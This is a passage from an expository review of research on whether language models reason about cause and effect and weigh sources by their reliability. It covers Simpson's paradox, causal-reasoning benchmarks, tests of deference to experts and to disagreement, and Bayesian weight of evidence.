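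Treatment A had the higher success rate for both small and large stones, so it looks like the better choice for either kind. But an adviser who looked only at the bottom row would recommend B. Statisticians call this reversal Simpson's paradox. It arises here because doctors gave A mostly to patients with large stones, which are harder to clear by any method, and B mostly to patients with small ones. Stone size is a confounder, a factor that influences both the treatment people get and how they fare.

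The overall success rate for a treatment $x$ averages the rates for each stone size $s$, weighted by how common that size was among the patients who got $x$:

$$P(\text{success} \mid x) = \sum_s P(\text{success} \mid x, s)\, P(s \mid x)$$

To find what would happen if everyone got $x$, the adviser has to weight by how common each size is among all the patients:

$$P(\text{success} \mid \text{do}(x)) = \sum_s P(\text{success} \mid x, s)\, P(s)$$

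Small stones make up 357 of the 700 cases, or 51%. With success rates weighted by stone size, Treatment A succeeds in $0.51 \times 0.931 + 0.49 \times 0.730 \approx 83\%$ of cases, and B in $0.51 \times 0.867 + 0.49 \times 0.688 \approx 78\%$. *Causal Confirmation Measures* applies the same correction and also ranks A first. A careful adviser would also mention that the gap of about five points could be due to chance, since its standard error is more than three points.

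*Causal Probabilistic Programming via Magmadic Do-Notation* (2026) shows the difference in code, using a disease with two variants. One program averages the outcomes of only the patients who got a treatment, which repeats the mistake. The other assigns treatments at random inside a model of the disease and then estimates the outcome.

Splitting the data is not always right. Suppose the numbers in the table stay the same, but the first row is for patients who had no infection after the operation and the second is for those who had one. Suppose also that doctors chose between the treatments by tossing a coin. Treatment A then leads to infection in 263 of 350 patients, and B in only 80. Preventing infection is part of the benefit of B, so the bottom row gives the right comparison and the adviser should recommend B, the opposite of the advice in the original case.

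So the adviser needs to know three things that aren't in the table: the stones' size was set before anyone chose a treatment, size influenced that choice, and nothing else important did. If doctors also kept frail patients away from open surgery, splitting the data by frailty as well could again change which treatment looks better. *Simpson's Paradox with Any Given Number of Factors* (2025) raises this concern about using big data to establish what a treatment does.

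A counterfactual question requires still more. Suppose that treatment B failed for a man with a large stone, and a court wants to know whether A would have worked instead. Suppose also that the success rates for large stones came from a perfect trial. B fails for 31 patients in 100, and A cures about 4 more in 100 than B does. If A would cure everyone B cures, it would cure only about 4 of those 31, which gives the man a 14% chance. If A would fail only for patients whom B would cure, his chance is 100%. The success rates are consistent with any chance in between, so the court can't determine from them whether A would probably have cured him.

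### Tests that supply the facts

The first large tests of whether language models can reason about cause and effect date from 2023. In Corr2Cause, Zhijing Jin and colleagues told models which of several abstract variables were correlated and asked whether a causal claim followed. The seventeen models tested did little better than guessing. Extra training on such questions raised their scores, but much of the gain disappeared when the researchers renamed the variables or reworded the text.

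CLadder, from a group that Jin also led, is closer to the kidney-stone problem. A program writes a short story that states what influences what, adds some probabilities and asks a yes-or-no question. The ten types of question cover Pearl's three levels. Models of the time scored slightly above chance, and Jin's group concluded that they might still be far from reasoning reliably about causes.

Current models score over 90% on CLadder. In *Evaluating Causal Reasoning in LLMs*, Clarke, Karn and colleagues (2026) generated 9,866 new CLadder questions, and GPT-5.5 got 95% right when it could reason before answering. They then examined how much such a score means and found that the generated questions contain clues to their answers. In one type of question, the story includes a correlation that has no bearing on the answer. The right answer is always "no" if the question asks whether one thing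 affects another, and always "yes" if it asks whether one thing does not affect another.

To test how many questions could be answered from such clues alone, Clarke and colleagues trained a random forest, a simple statistical method that combines many decision trees. Its inputs were features such as the question's length, whether it contained words like "increase", and the sizes of a few of its numbers. It got 87% right without access to the causal story. When the researchers removed the background and the statement of what influences what from the questions, the accuracy of five leading language models fell by 0.6 to 4.2 percentage points. When they removed the probabilities needed for the calculation, the models still scored 11 to 21 points above chance.

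Clarke and colleagues think the models most likely saw CLadder questions in training and learned the clues. For the best models, this may not be the whole explanation.

GPT-5.2's score rose from 76% to 92% when it could reason before answering, which is hard to explain if it was only recognising clues. Someone who knows that smoking damages lungs would also beat chance on a question about smoking with the numbers missing. Still, a score that a random forest can nearly match is poor evidence of causal reasoning, so CLadder is no longer much help to a buyer judging whether a model can reason about cause and effect.

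On CounterBench, a separate set of counterfactual questions, every model from GPT-3.5 to GPT-5.6 Sol scored between 49% and 52%, close to chance, while the random forest scored 79%. Clarke and colleagues take this as a failure to generalise. However, they prompted the models for one-word answers, and such uniform scores may reflect the set-up as much as the models' abilities.

Models do very well when a problem states all the rules and asks only what follows from them. *Causal Reasoning Favors Encoders* (2025) reports that GPT-5 scored 99.9% on problems that chain together up to 11 steps. This is deduction, which the proofs had already shown to be a strength of models. Models have more trouble when a question changes the facts of a problem. In *Better Think Thrice*, Lin, Xu and colleagues (2026) describe models that do well on reasoning tests as brittle on counterfactual questions. They developed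 a check on whether a model carries out interventions and counterfactual predictions consistently, and found that discarding answers that fail it improves performance.

### Answers that change with the wording

A client rarely states the rules or names the confounder. In *Ice Cream Doesn't Cause Drowning*, Du, Chen and colleagues (2025) tested how much models depend on such help. They gave ten models raw data containing 15 kinds of statistical trap, including Simpson's paradox, and asked each question in five versions. In the easiest version, they named the confounder and told the model to adjust for it. In the hardest, they asked only whether the treatment affected the outcome.

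The best of the ten models, OpenAI's o4-mini, earned 61% of the marks on the easiest versions and 18% on the hardest. When it could write and run code to analyse the data, it earned 57% on the easiest and 33% on the hardest. These models are well out of date, so their scores are weak evidence of what an agent would do now. The test's design is still good for assessing advice, because a patient who asks about kidney stones will phrase the question like the hardest version.

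In a smaller experiment, Du and colleagues made up data on a drink's health effects and changed only the drink's name. GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 Flash judged the drink beneficial when it was called HealthPlus and harmful when it was called UltraSugar, whatever the data showed. Claude 3.5 Sonnet called it beneficial every time, so its answer depended on neither the name nor the data. Clear data should outweigh the name, even though it is reasonable to be suspicious of a drink called UltraSugar.

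Clarke and colleagues found similar evidence for a newer model, GPT-5.2. They deleted one token at a time from CLadder questions and ran each altered question 100 times. The model answered one question correctly every time, but after they deleted "hard" from "hard-working", it was wrong almost every time. On another question, which differed in little except the names of the variables, it was right 8% of the time, and deleting any one of several unimportant tokens raised this to nearly 100%. These results show that two clients with the same problem could get opposite answers because they described it differently. The researchers chose these cases because they were striking, so we can't tell from them how often such flips occur.

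### Invented worlds

On familiar subjects, it is hard to tell whether a language model is reasoning or recalling its training data. A model that advises against antibiotics for a cold may only be repeating what doctors have written, although that advice is still good enough for the patient. To rule out recall, several groups have built simulated worlds whose causal relationships don't appear in any textbook.

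*DiscoverPhysics* (Wiemann, Smith and colleagues, 2026) tests AI agents in 22 worlds with unusual laws of motion, some with invisible particles or forces that change over time. An agent places test particles, watches how they move, and submits an explanation and a program that predicts motion. It passes only if both are right. Claude Opus 4.7 passed 26% of the time on a single attempt and solved half the worlds at least once in five attempts. GPT-5.5 made the most accurate predictions but passed only 22% of the time because its explanations were worse. Wiemann and colleagues think GPT-5.5 tended to settle on a law early and then adjust the numbers. Both models did worst where something important was hidden.

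Part of the weakness seems to lie in how agents keep track of their ideas. In *EvoSCM* (Zhao, Li and colleagues, 2026), agents maintain several explicit, rival causal models. The agent chooses an experiment on which the models disagree, records what each predicts, revises the ones that turn out wrong, and checks the revised models against all the earlier results. This raised GPT-5.5's single-attempt pass rate on DiscoverPhysics from 7% to 56%. Wiemann and colleagues measured a starting rate of 22%, so the two papers' scores are not directly comparable, but the large gain within one set-up suggests that the same language model can reason about causes much better with the right software around it.

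Chen, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026), in *ACED*, set a task more like an adviser's. Something has gone wrong with a system, such as a greenhouse or a hospital ward, and the agent has to recommend a fix. It can choose among about 25 controls and run up to 15 experiments. The researchers assigned the causal role of each control at random, so that knowing about real greenhouses doesn't help. They scored a recommendation $a$ by the share of the possible improvement it achieved:

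$$B(a) = \max\left(0, \frac{U(a) - U(\text{nothing})}{U(a^{*}) - U(\text{nothing})}\right)$$

Here $U$ is the true average outcome and $a^{*}$ is the best fix an exhaustive search could find. The agent passes if $B$ is at least 0.9 and its account of the causes is mostly correct. GPT-6 Astra passed in 43% of worlds, GPT-6.1 Sol in 32% and Claude Opus 5.5 in 17%. Gemini 3.1 Pro and all the open-weight models, whose internal numbers anyone can download, each passed in less than 4%.

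How often the agents found a working fix, leaving aside their explanations, depended heavily on the kind of problem:

| What makes the problem hard | Claude Opus 5.5 | GPT-6 Astra | GPT-6.1 Sol |
|---|---|---|---|
| One control improves the reported outcome but not the real one | 72% | 78% | 72% |
| The correlation points in the wrong direction | 38% | 56% | 39% |
| Two separate causes each explain part of the loss | 2% | 6% | 0% |
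| A treatment helps one subgroup and harms another | 0% | 6% | 0% |

The last two rows should worry anyone who wants medical advice from an agent, since patients often have more than one condition and respond differently to the same drug. The first two rows are more encouraging, because the best agents solved more than half of those problems, and an agent that only followed correlations would fail them.

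Chen and colleagues also tried a procedure without a language model, which ranks the controls by their correlation with the outcome and then tests them by experiment. It found a working fix in 51% of worlds, compared with 53% for GPT-6 Astra. This is a poor result for the language model, but it also counts against critics who use "correlation" as an insult. Correlations are a good guide to what to test, and the harm comes from acting on them without testing.

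The best agents did far better when the researchers stated the causal question, getting 90% to 94% right on a companion set of causal questions and decisions. Gemini 3.1 Pro was among them, although it almost never repaired a failing system. Working out what to ask is apparently a separate skill, and it is the one clients hire an adviser for.

In *Can LLMs Uncover Hidden Physical Laws through Free Exploration?*, Yang, Wang and colleagues (2026) put agents in a simulated room where one physical law differed from the real one, and told them only to explore. GPT-6 Astra discovered the altered law and supported it with experiments in 17% of runs, while eleven other models never did. In one scene, a red ball started to move while the agent was holding a blue one. Astra dropped its plan so that it could investigate, but Gemini 3.7 Flash continued with its planned tests. When Yang and colleagues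 told Astra that a law might have changed and gave it a clue, its success rate rose to 29%.

Agents also reported causes that didn't exist. For a room with ordinary physics, the language model grading the agents' reports rejected 36% of them for inventing altered laws of physics or giving unsupported explanations. A medical adviser who makes this mistake could recommend treatment for a healthy patient.

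These tests are harder than giving most advice in that the agent has to discover causes from scratch, whereas a doctor's agent can draw on a century of trials to learn what a drug does. But they are easier in that the agent can run 15 experiments, which it couldn't do on a patient. The results are therefore a better guide to how agents handle unprecedented problems than common ones.

### What reliable performance would prove

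Richens and Everitt (2024) prove in *Robust agents learn causal world models* that an agent that makes good decisions under a wide enough range of changes to its environment must have learned an approximate causal model of that environment.

They measure the quality of decisions by regret, the amount by which an agent's average result falls short of the best possible:

$$\delta = \mathbb{E}^{\pi^{*}}[U] - \mathbb{E}^{\pi}[U]$$

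An agent's regret is how much worse things turn out under its way of deciding than under the best way. If regret stays below $\delta$ under every change of a certain kind, anyone who can observe the agent's decisions can reconstruct the causal relations behind the outcome. The error in the reconstructed probabilities shrinks to zero as $\delta$ does.

The proof works by finding the points at which the agent changes its mind. For example, suppose that a doctor gains one point for treating a bacterial infection or leaving a viral one alone, and loses one point otherwise. An unknown share $p$ of the ward's patients have a bacterial infection. Now an experimenter gives a randomly chosen patient a bacterial infection with probability $q$, and tells the doctor the value of $q$ but not whether it happened. A doctor who decides well will treat when the total chance of a bacterial infection exceeds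 one half, so the switch comes where

$$q + (1 - q)\,p = \tfrac{1}{2}$$

If the doctor starts treating at $q = 0.375$, then $p$ must be 0.2, so the experimenter has learned the infection rate just by watching the doctor's decisions. The experimenter could also vaccinate the whole ward and repeat the exercise to learn what the doctor knows about the vaccine's effect.

Richens and Everitt describe a doctor who moves to a ward where the patients have already had an unfamiliar treatment. To keep making good decisions without trial and error, the doctor has to know how that treatment affects diseases and how the diseases produce symptoms. A medical AI would need the same knowledge to do as well as the doctor.

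The theorem doesn't depend on how the agent was built or trained, so it doesn't support the view that a system trained on text can't have a causal model. Learning one depends on having enough information in the training data, and text contains a great deal, including reports of experiments in which people intervened and recorded the results.

But the theorem can't show that any actual language model has a causal model, because it applies only to agents that do well under changes to every relevant variable. ACED suggests that current agents don't. If an agent does well under only some changes, Richens and Everitt expect it to have learned only part of the causal structure. The theorem also assumes that the best decision depends on the state of the environment, and it excludes some finely balanced cases.

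A further assumption, which matters more for advice, is that the agent's decision does not alter the parts of the environment that determine how well things turn out. This holds when a doctor diagnoses a disease, but not when the doctor treats it, since treatment is meant to alter the disease. Richens and Everitt expect the result to extend to such cases. But a follow-up, *General agents contain world models* (2025), shows that an agent that looks only at the immediate result of each step can act optimally without learning how its actions change the world. A chatbot that users rate on each reply somewhat resembles such an agent.

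### Looking inside the model

Researchers can also examine a model's internal activity. In an early success described by Richens and Everitt, researchers trained a small language model only on lists of legal moves in Othello, a board game in which players flip each other's discs. They found a representation of the board inside the model, although the training data never included the board itself. When they altered that representation, the model's predicted moves changed to suit the altered board, even for positions outside its training data. So training on sequences of symbols can produce a working model of what the symbols describe, at least for a game with a few simple rules.

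In 2025, Anthropic published a study of what happens inside its model Claude 3.5 Haiku during a diagnosis. The model read about a woman 30 weeks pregnant with pain below the ribs, high blood pressure and slightly abnormal liver tests, and had to name one more symptom to ask about. It chose disturbed vision, a sign of pre-eclampsia, which is a dangerous complication of pregnancy. The text didn't mention pre-eclampsia, but the researchers found that internal features linked to it were active. When they suppressed those features, the model asked about loss of appetite, which would fit a problem with the bile ducts.

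This is good evidence that the model reached its question through a diagnosis rather than directly from the wording of the case. It is weaker evidence of a causal model, because knowing that pre-eclampsia and disturbed vision occur together is enough to ask the right question, and that is knowledge at Pearl's lowest level. To find out whether the model understands what the disease does, researchers would have to trace how it chooses a treatment. Anthropic's researchers also reported that their method satisfyingly explained only about a quarter of the prompts they tried.

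## How agents judge whether a source is reliable

Advisers rarely see the facts of a case directly. A legal agent reads witness statements and a medical agent reads clinical trial reports, and sometimes two sources contradict each other. Premise 3 of the critics' argument is that a language model then goes by wording and reputation and ignores reliability. Reliability is how often a source turns out to be right, while credibility is how much a reader believes it. An adviser judges sources well when the most reliable ones have the most influence on its answer.

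Judging sources means recognising which one is more reliable and letting that affect the conclusion. People sometimes do only the first. A juror may agree that a witness has a history of lying and still vote the witness's way because the testimony was vivid. Language models can fail in the same way, and a test that only checks whether they recognise the more reliable source won't detect it.

### Rating news outlets

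The critics have run their own experiment on recognition. In *The simulation of judgment in LLMs*, which Quattrociocchi co-wrote, Loru, Nudo and colleagues (2025) gave six language models the homepages of 2,286 English-language news sites and asked whether each outlet was reliable, without defining "reliable". They compared the answers with the ratings of NewsGuard, whose journalists score each site from 0 to 100 and count it as reliable if it gets at least 60. The nine criteria, listed in *News credibility labels have limited average effects on news diet quality*, include correcting errors and disclosing who owns the site. NewsGuard is a reasonable benchmark because expert raters mostly agree with one another, as *High level of correspondence across different news domain quality rating sets* reports.

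The models labelled as unreliable between 85% and 97% of the sites that NewsGuard rates unreliable. They agreed with NewsGuard less often on the sites it rates reliable. GPT-4o mini called 32% of those sites unreliable, and Llama 4 Maverick called 35% unreliable. The pattern was similar with a second rater, Media Bias/Fact Check, which covered 916 of the sites. The models often agreed with it on more than 90% of the sites at the top and bottom of its ratings, but GPT-4o mini and Llama 4 Maverick called about three quarters of the sites in the middle unreliable.

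Among sites that NewsGuard considers reliable, the models also wrongly rejected right-leaning ones more often than centrist or left-leaning ones. Loru and colleagues attribute this to the training text rather than to partisanship. They think extremist language and misinformation often occur together in that text, so the models underrate reputable conservative outlets that share some of the vocabulary. If so, the models are relying on a spurious correlation, and this is the paper's best evidence for premise 3. Someone who asked such a model to gather press coverage of a tax bill would get a skewed selection and probably wouldn't notice.

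Loru and colleagues put more weight on the finding that the models rated sites nearly as well when given only the web address. On a scale that penalises both misses and false alarms, where 1 is perfect, Gemini 1.5 Flash scored 0.78 from the address and 0.86 from the homepage, and GPT-4o mini scored 0.77 and 0.79. The models therefore seem to rely mostly on what they already associate with the name. But a well-informed reader would also use what they remembered about an outlet, because a homepage can't show whether it has published falsehoods for years. The experiment doesn't show whether the models had learned the outlets' records or only their reputations.

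To compare agents with people, the researchers had 50 Italian volunteers and a set of agents running on Gemini 2.0 Flash follow the same procedure. Each chose five criteria from a list of six, ranked them, read a site's homepage and up to two articles, and gave a verdict. On the 27 Italian sites that both groups rated, the agents rejected every site NewsGuard considers unreliable, along with many it considers reliable. The volunteers' verdicts were almost unrelated to NewsGuard's.

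In this experiment, the agents and the volunteers both ranked factual accuracy first. The agents next favoured transparency about ownership, which professional fact-checkers also look for. The volunteers rarely chose it and said they relied more on wording, such as emotive language and professional writing.

Loru and colleagues nevertheless conclude that people assess accuracy by understanding the content, while models rely on word associations. Their data can't establish this, because the rankings and verdicts they collected from both groups don't show how either group arrived at them. The models are also old, dating from 2024 or early 2025, and the human comparison used a tiny sample of sites. Above all, nobody in the experiment had to use a source to answer a question.

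### Swapping two track records

In *What Counts as Evidence?*, Zhang, Jiang and Lu (2026) tested recognition and influence separately in 13 models. They wrote 500 short fictional cases set in places such as libraries, hotels and warehouses. In one, the question is which cabinet holds a reference binder at 14:00. One observer's evidence points to the upper cabinet, and a second observer's points to the lower one. Each observer has made eight earlier reports that somebody later checked.

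The test then runs as follows:

1. In the first version of the case, the first observer was right in seven of the eight earlier reports and the second in four.
2. In the second version, the researchers swap the two track records and leave everything else alone.
3. In one request, they ask the model which observer has the better record. This measures recognition.
4. In a separate request, where the model cannot see its earlier answer, they ask which cabinet the evidence supports. This measures influence.

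Call the second observer's answer B. The swap effect is the change in how often the model chooses B:

$$\Delta_{\text{hist}} = P(\text{B} \mid \text{second observer has the better record}) - P(\text{B} \mid \text{first observer has the better record})$$

If a model chooses B in 10% of cases before the swap and 43% after it, the effect is 33 percentage points. A model that ignores track records scores 0, and one that always sides with the better record scores 100. In other versions of the cases, Zhang and colleagues reversed the order of the paragraphs, which shouldn't matter at all. These are the results for some of the stronger models on the 300 most tightly controlled cases:

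| Model | Recognises the better record | Moves when the records swap | Moves when the paragraphs swap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.8-27B | 99.5% | 0 points | 8 points |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 99.2% | 1 point | 44 points |
| GPT-5.4 | 100% | 6 points | 14 points |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 98.8% | 33 points | 2 points |
| Grok 4.3 | 100% | 73 points | 6 points |
| Kimi-K2.6 | 100% | 88 points | 1 point |
| GPT-6 Sol | 100% | 100 points | 0 points |

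All seven models could almost always say which observer had the better record, but how much they relied on that record in their conclusions ranged from not at all to completely. Failure to recognize the better observer doesn't explain the low scores. Even in cases where Qwen3.5-27B correctly named the better observer both times, its swap effect was below one point. Its answers depended far more on which paragraph came first.

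The recognition scores slightly overstate how well the agents compare records, because they cover only pairs of observers with different records. When both observers had been right seven times out of eight, Qwen3.5-27B never identified their records as equal, GPT-5.4 did so only 4% of the time, and GPT-6 Sol did so 99% of the time.

Zhang and colleagues do not mark the cabinet answers as right or wrong, because the evidence leaves the question open. Neither observer's evidence shows the binder's complete label, so either of them may have seen a different binder. Their reports describe where the binder was at 12:00, and somebody could have moved it by 14:00. A careful reader might also take into account the trusted record of where it was at 10:00. Eight earlier reports are also a small sample, since an observer who guessed between two answers would get at least seven right about 3.5% of the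 time.

Even so, a swap effect of zero is hard to defend. On a question with two possible answers, an observer who is right half the time is no more useful than a coin toss. *Invisibilization as a Source of Probability Bias in Language Models* (2026) states that a report from a source that is right with probability $q$ can multiply the odds of a claim by at most $q/(1-q)$. This limit is 7 for the better observer and 1 for the worse one, whose report therefore leaves the odds unchanged. If the records are a fair guide and nothing else favours either side, an adviser who always backs the better observer will be right about seven times in eight. GPT-6 Sol's score of 100 is therefore sensible on a test that forces a choice, though it may look extreme.

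When the researchers added a trusted check of where the binder was at 14:00, the stronger models answered correctly in 97% to 100% of cases. Qwen3.8-27B and GPT-6 Sol both scored 100%. A buyer who compared these two on questions with known answers like these would have seen no difference, although only one of them used track records.

Part of the gap may come from the set-up. Zhang and colleagues turned off step-by-step reasoning in the open-weight Qwen models but ran the commercial models on their makers' usual settings. That can't explain the whole gap, because GPT-5.4 and GPT-6 Sol both come from OpenAI and differ by 94 points.

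### Telling a model to use what it knows

The researchers then tried to get three Qwen models to use the track records by adding text, but no new evidence, just before the question. They measured the swap effect again on all 500 cases.

| Text added before the question | Qwen3.5-9B | Qwen3.5-27B | Qwen3.6-27B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.4 | 1.0 | 4.6 |
| Irrelevant text of about the same length as the ledger | 0.6 | 0.2 | 0.8 |
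| The relevant facts again, in prose | 0.2 | 25.6 | 13.6 |
| The same facts, arranged as a ledger | 0.2 | 25.2 | 17.8 |
| The ledger and a rule for weighing evidence | 0.6 | 64.4 | 65.0 |

The rule required the models to consider each source's past reliability, the quality of the current evidence, whether the reports were independent and when the events happened, and not to decide by the order of the text. It didn't suggest an answer. It raised the swap effect by 39 and 47 points in the two larger models, while arranging the facts more neatly made little difference.

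So these two models could use track records but mostly didn't until somebody told them to. This matters to buyers because the vendor writes standing instructions that most users never see, so two legal products built on the same model could treat an unreliable witness quite differently. But instructions don't always work. The smallest model hardly responded to the records under any of the five conditions, and in a separate test Qwen3.8-27B stayed at zero even when Zhang and colleagues stated how many reports each observer had got right.

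### When there is no track record

Outside experiments, sources don't come labeled with their success rates, so an agent may have to judge a source by its type. Schuster, Gautam and Markert (2026), in *Whose Facts Win?*, gave 13 open models pairs of tables that differed on one fact, such as a person's nationality. All the people, places and sources were fictional, so the models couldn't recall the answer or the source's reputation. They measured how much a model's probabilities shifted when they attached a source to each table.

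The models tended to believe government agencies over newspapers, and newspapers over private individuals and social media accounts. Eleven of the 13 models ranked both kinds of institution above both kinds of individual. The models also favoured newspapers with more readers and accounts with more followers. This ranking is defensible as a rule of thumb, since a civil registry is usually a better source for somebody's date of birth than a stranger on the internet. But the ranking is a poor guide when the government is a party to the dispute.

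The models' preference for government sources was also easy to overturn. When Schuster and colleagues showed the social media table twice under the same account name, all 13 models came to prefer it to the government's. When they showed it once but named two accounts that supported it, the models stuck with the government. Repetition therefore swayed the models more than a second supporter did, even though a second supporter is better evidence. A public relations firm could exploit this by posting one claim on many pages. Telling the models to ignore repetition helped, but usually not enough. Extra training combined with a reminder about credibility worked better, cutting the effect of repetition by up to 79% in one small model.

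This is close to what premise 3 predicts. However, the researchers measured the probabilities the models assigned to one-letter answers, without letting them reason first, and the largest models tested were comparable to commercial ones from 2024.

Real sources have reputations, which can influence an agent's choice. *In Agents We Trust, but Who Do Agents Trust?* (Khan, Amani and colleagues, 2026) tested twelve models on pairs of articles with the same content but different labels. It also had the models choose among three articles on each of 3,855 news events, one each from a left-leaning, a centrist and a right-leaning outlet. Swapping the outlets' names noticeably changed which articles the models picked. Telling the models not to favour any source had little effect, and sometimes strengthened their preference for left-leaning and centrist articles.

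The models did, however, weigh a journal's name according to the topic, as a sensible reader would. When they chose papers for a seminar, they picked the one labelled *New England Journal of Medicine* 96% of the time if the topic was health, and 19% of the time if it was computer vision. *Whom to Trust About the Unseen* (2026) describes a similar pattern with track records. Most of the six models it covers trusted an accurate forecaster of river levels on other natural causes, but not on what spirits do.

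Khan and colleagues also tested a simple version of the word-association theory, in which a model ranks an outlet highly because its name often appears near the phrase "journalistic standards". If so, counts of how often the two appear together in training text should predict the ranking. In ten large collections of such text, they didn't. Fox News had high counts and a low ranking, while the BBC and CNN had low counts and high rankings. This rules out only the simple version of the theory, because the models may still have picked up reputations from subtler patterns in the text.

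An agent can only make good use of a source's reputation if it identifies the source correctly. One small model, GPT-4.1 Nano, preferred Associated Press Fact Check to its rivals 80% of the time when given the full name, and 53% of the time when given the organisation's handle on X. A model that can miss a genuine source because of how its name is written may also accept a fake one with a convincing name.

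### Deference to people who claim expertise

Readers are usually wise to believe a cardiologist about hearts. *BAIT* (2026), which tests whether models can spot biased passages in the news, treats an appeal to expertise as biased when a credential replaces the evidence instead of accompanying it. For example, a leading nutritionist might call a new formula "potentially devastating" for children and give no data, leaving the reader with only the credential to judge by. The reader could assess the claim if the nutritionist reported a 12% rise in bad outcomes among 4,200 people.

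*Who Endorsed It?* (Mammen, Joswin and Venkitachalam, 2026) measured how models' deference to a person changes with that person's rank. The researchers gave 11 small open models exam questions in medicine, law and mathematics, and added a one-line hint claiming that a person had endorsed a particular answer. In medicine the person ranged from a first-year student to a board-certified physician, and in law from an undergraduate to a senior legal counsel. The models tended to follow the hint more when the person's rank was higher, whether the hint was right or wrong. They also tended to become more confident in the wrong answers they had taken from senior people.

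A small version of DeepSeek-R1 answered 54% of one set of medical questions correctly without a hint. Its score fell by 2 percentage points with a wrong hint from a first-year student and by 36 points when the wrong hint came from a physician. A correct hint from the physician raised its score by 38 points.

That looks alarming, but the researchers decided how often the physician was wrong. With correct hints the model scored about 92%, and with wrong ones about 19%. If the physician is right on a share $p$ of the questions, the model's expected score is

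$$0.92\,p + 0.19\,(1 - p)$$

This beats 54% as long as $p$ is above about 0.48. A qualified doctor should reach that on a medical exam, so a model this weak is better off deferring. The danger is that anyone can type "a board-certified physician thinks", and the model cannot check whether it is true.

Mammen and colleagues also recorded the models' internal activity as they processed answers written in a professor's style and in a schoolchild's, with no mention of who wrote them. Subtracting the difference between the two from a model's activity made it less likely to follow a wrong hint from a labelled expert. This suggests that the models process an expert's title and expert-sounding prose in partly the same way, which supports the critics' case.

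Deference is much harder to excuse when the answer is in the text the model was given. Bajaj and Tiganj (2026), in *Who Do LLMs Trust?*, gave four models a passage and a yes-or-no question about it. On their own, the models got roughly 11% of the questions wrong. When the prompt claimed that nine experts had all given the wrong answer, the models agreed with them 37% of the time. When it attributed the same wrong answer to nine other language models, they agreed 16% of the time. Nine experts are unlikely to all misread a short passage, so a reader might reasonably check it again, but checking should have led back to the right answer.

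### When a second opinion does harm

Developers often have a second model review an agent's work. In *When Expert Disagreement Hurts*, Tang and Lin (2026) tested what happens when the reviewer disagrees. They used 1,989 yes-or-no questions about medical abstracts, scientific claims and contracts, each with a passage of evidence. After the model answered, they told it that another assistant had reached the opposite conclusion. They either described that assistant as a specialist or gave no description.

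A specialist's disagreement lowered the accuracy of all five models in the main test, by between 2 and 16 points. The models did change wrong answers more readily than right ones, but a model that is usually right has many more right answers to lose. If $a$ is the share of first answers that were right, $b$ the rate at which the model changes wrong answers and $h$ the rate at which it changes right ones, then a second look helps only when

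$$\frac{b}{h} > \frac{a}{1-a}$$

In one version, the specialist also gave a short argument. GPT-4o mini, which initially answered 91.8% of the questions correctly, then corrected 70% of its mistakes but abandoned 27.7% of its correct answers. In a thousand questions, that gains about 57 correct answers and loses about 254. To break even, the model would have had to be 11 times as likely to change a wrong answer as a right one, but it was only 2.5 times as likely.

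Most of this damage came from the disagreement rather than the specialist's title. When Tang and Lin attributed the same argument to an anonymous assistant and to a specialist, three older models changed their answers in 4 to 6 more cases per hundred for the specialist. The average increase for four newer models, including GPT-5.6-terra and Claude Opus 4.8, was 2 cases per hundred. The newer models still differed when the specialist gave only an answer. GPT-5.6-terra lost 9 points of accuracy, while Claude Opus 4.8 hardly changed any answers and lost no accuracy.

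The models also responded to information about the specialist's reliability. Grok 4.5 changed 8% of its answers in response to a specialist, 4% when the prompt added that the specialist might be wrong, and 12% when it mentioned a good track record. All five models tested this way moved in the right direction, which is some evidence against premise 3.

### Sources that an agent finds for itself

In these experiments, researchers gave the model its sources. A research agent has to find its own, and it can look for more evidence when something seems wrong. *DRNOISE* (2026) describes tests in which the web contains a misleading direct answer alongside underlying records that contradict it. The agents did not consistently check the records when the direct answer looked attractive. An agent advising the café owner might similarly repeat a law firm's blog post on Ohio contracts without opening the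 court decision the post summarises.

*Is Deep Research Reliable?* (2026) follows credible-looking false pages through an agent's work and shows that they can lead to false conclusions. Repetition may also mislead agents. *How Web Research Agents Interpret User Priorities* (2026) reports that agents in an earlier test, DeepHalluBench, favoured evidence they came across early or often.

On the real web, pages that look trustworthy are more often true, so an agent that judges by appearance will usually be right, and its mistakes will be hard to spot. *DeepStress* (2026) separates appearance from truth by generating artificial search results, in which a respectable-looking page can be false and a disreputable-looking one true. Buyers have little other evidence of how well an agent judges sources. *Autonomous Research Agents* (2026), a survey of the field, found no test that traces a claim from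 the report through the citation and the cited passage to the reliability of the source.

### What remains of premise 3

Premise 3 is false as a statement about all language models. The observers in the binder case were fictional, so GPT-6 Sol could not have recalled their reputations. Its answers still followed the observers' track records every time and hardly ever depended on the order of the text. The model did get the track records from words in the prompt, but a human reader would have too, and judging a source by its reliability means using its track record correctly.

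Reputation is often the best available evidence of reliability, so the contrast between them in the premise is also mistaken. Reputation misleads when it doesn't match reliability, as with a sound newspaper whose vocabulary resembles an extremist site's, or a stranger who claims to be a doctor.

The critics can still defend the narrower claim that some models don't use a source's reliability even when they can identify it, and that users can't easily tell which models these are. If a lawyer asks an agent which of two witnesses has the better record, a correct answer is no evidence that the agent used those records when writing its memo.

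## How agents weigh evidence and change their conclusions

After deciding which sources to believe, an adviser has to work out how much each report should change its conclusion. In simple cases, probability theory gives an exact answer, so researchers can compare the change in a model's stated probability with the correct change.

### How far a report should move a belief

Suppose the Ohio café owner suspects that her former manager now works for a rival, and puts the chance at 50%. A customer then says he saw the manager behind the rival's counter. If the manager does work there, the customer had an 80% chance of saying so. If not, there was still a 20% chance that he would say so, because he might have mistaken someone else for the manager. The report is four times as likely if her suspicion is true, so it multiplies the odds by 4:

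$$\frac{P(\text{true} \mid \text{report})}{P(\text{false} \mid \text{report})} = \frac{P(\text{true})}{P(\text{false})} \times \frac{P(\text{report} \mid \text{true})}{P(\text{report} \mid \text{false})}$$

The odds go from 1:1 to 4:1, which is a probability of 80%. The weight of evidence is the logarithm of that factor, often given in units called decibans:

$$W = 10 \log_{10} 4 \approx 6 \text{ decibans}$$

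Logarithms are convenient because the weights of independent reports, those that do not derive from the same original observation, can be added. If a second, equally reliable customer saw the manager there on another day, her report adds another 6 decibans, raising the odds to 16:1 and the probability to 94%. But if she only repeats what the first customer told her, adding 6 decibans would count the same evidence twice. The café owner would have heard the repeat whether or not the sighting was genuine, so its weight is zero and the owner's belief should stay at 80%.

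Many cases fall in between. Two customers may have looked through the same steamed-up window on the same evening, so anything that misled one probably misled the other. Together, their reports are worth more than one report but less than two independent ones.

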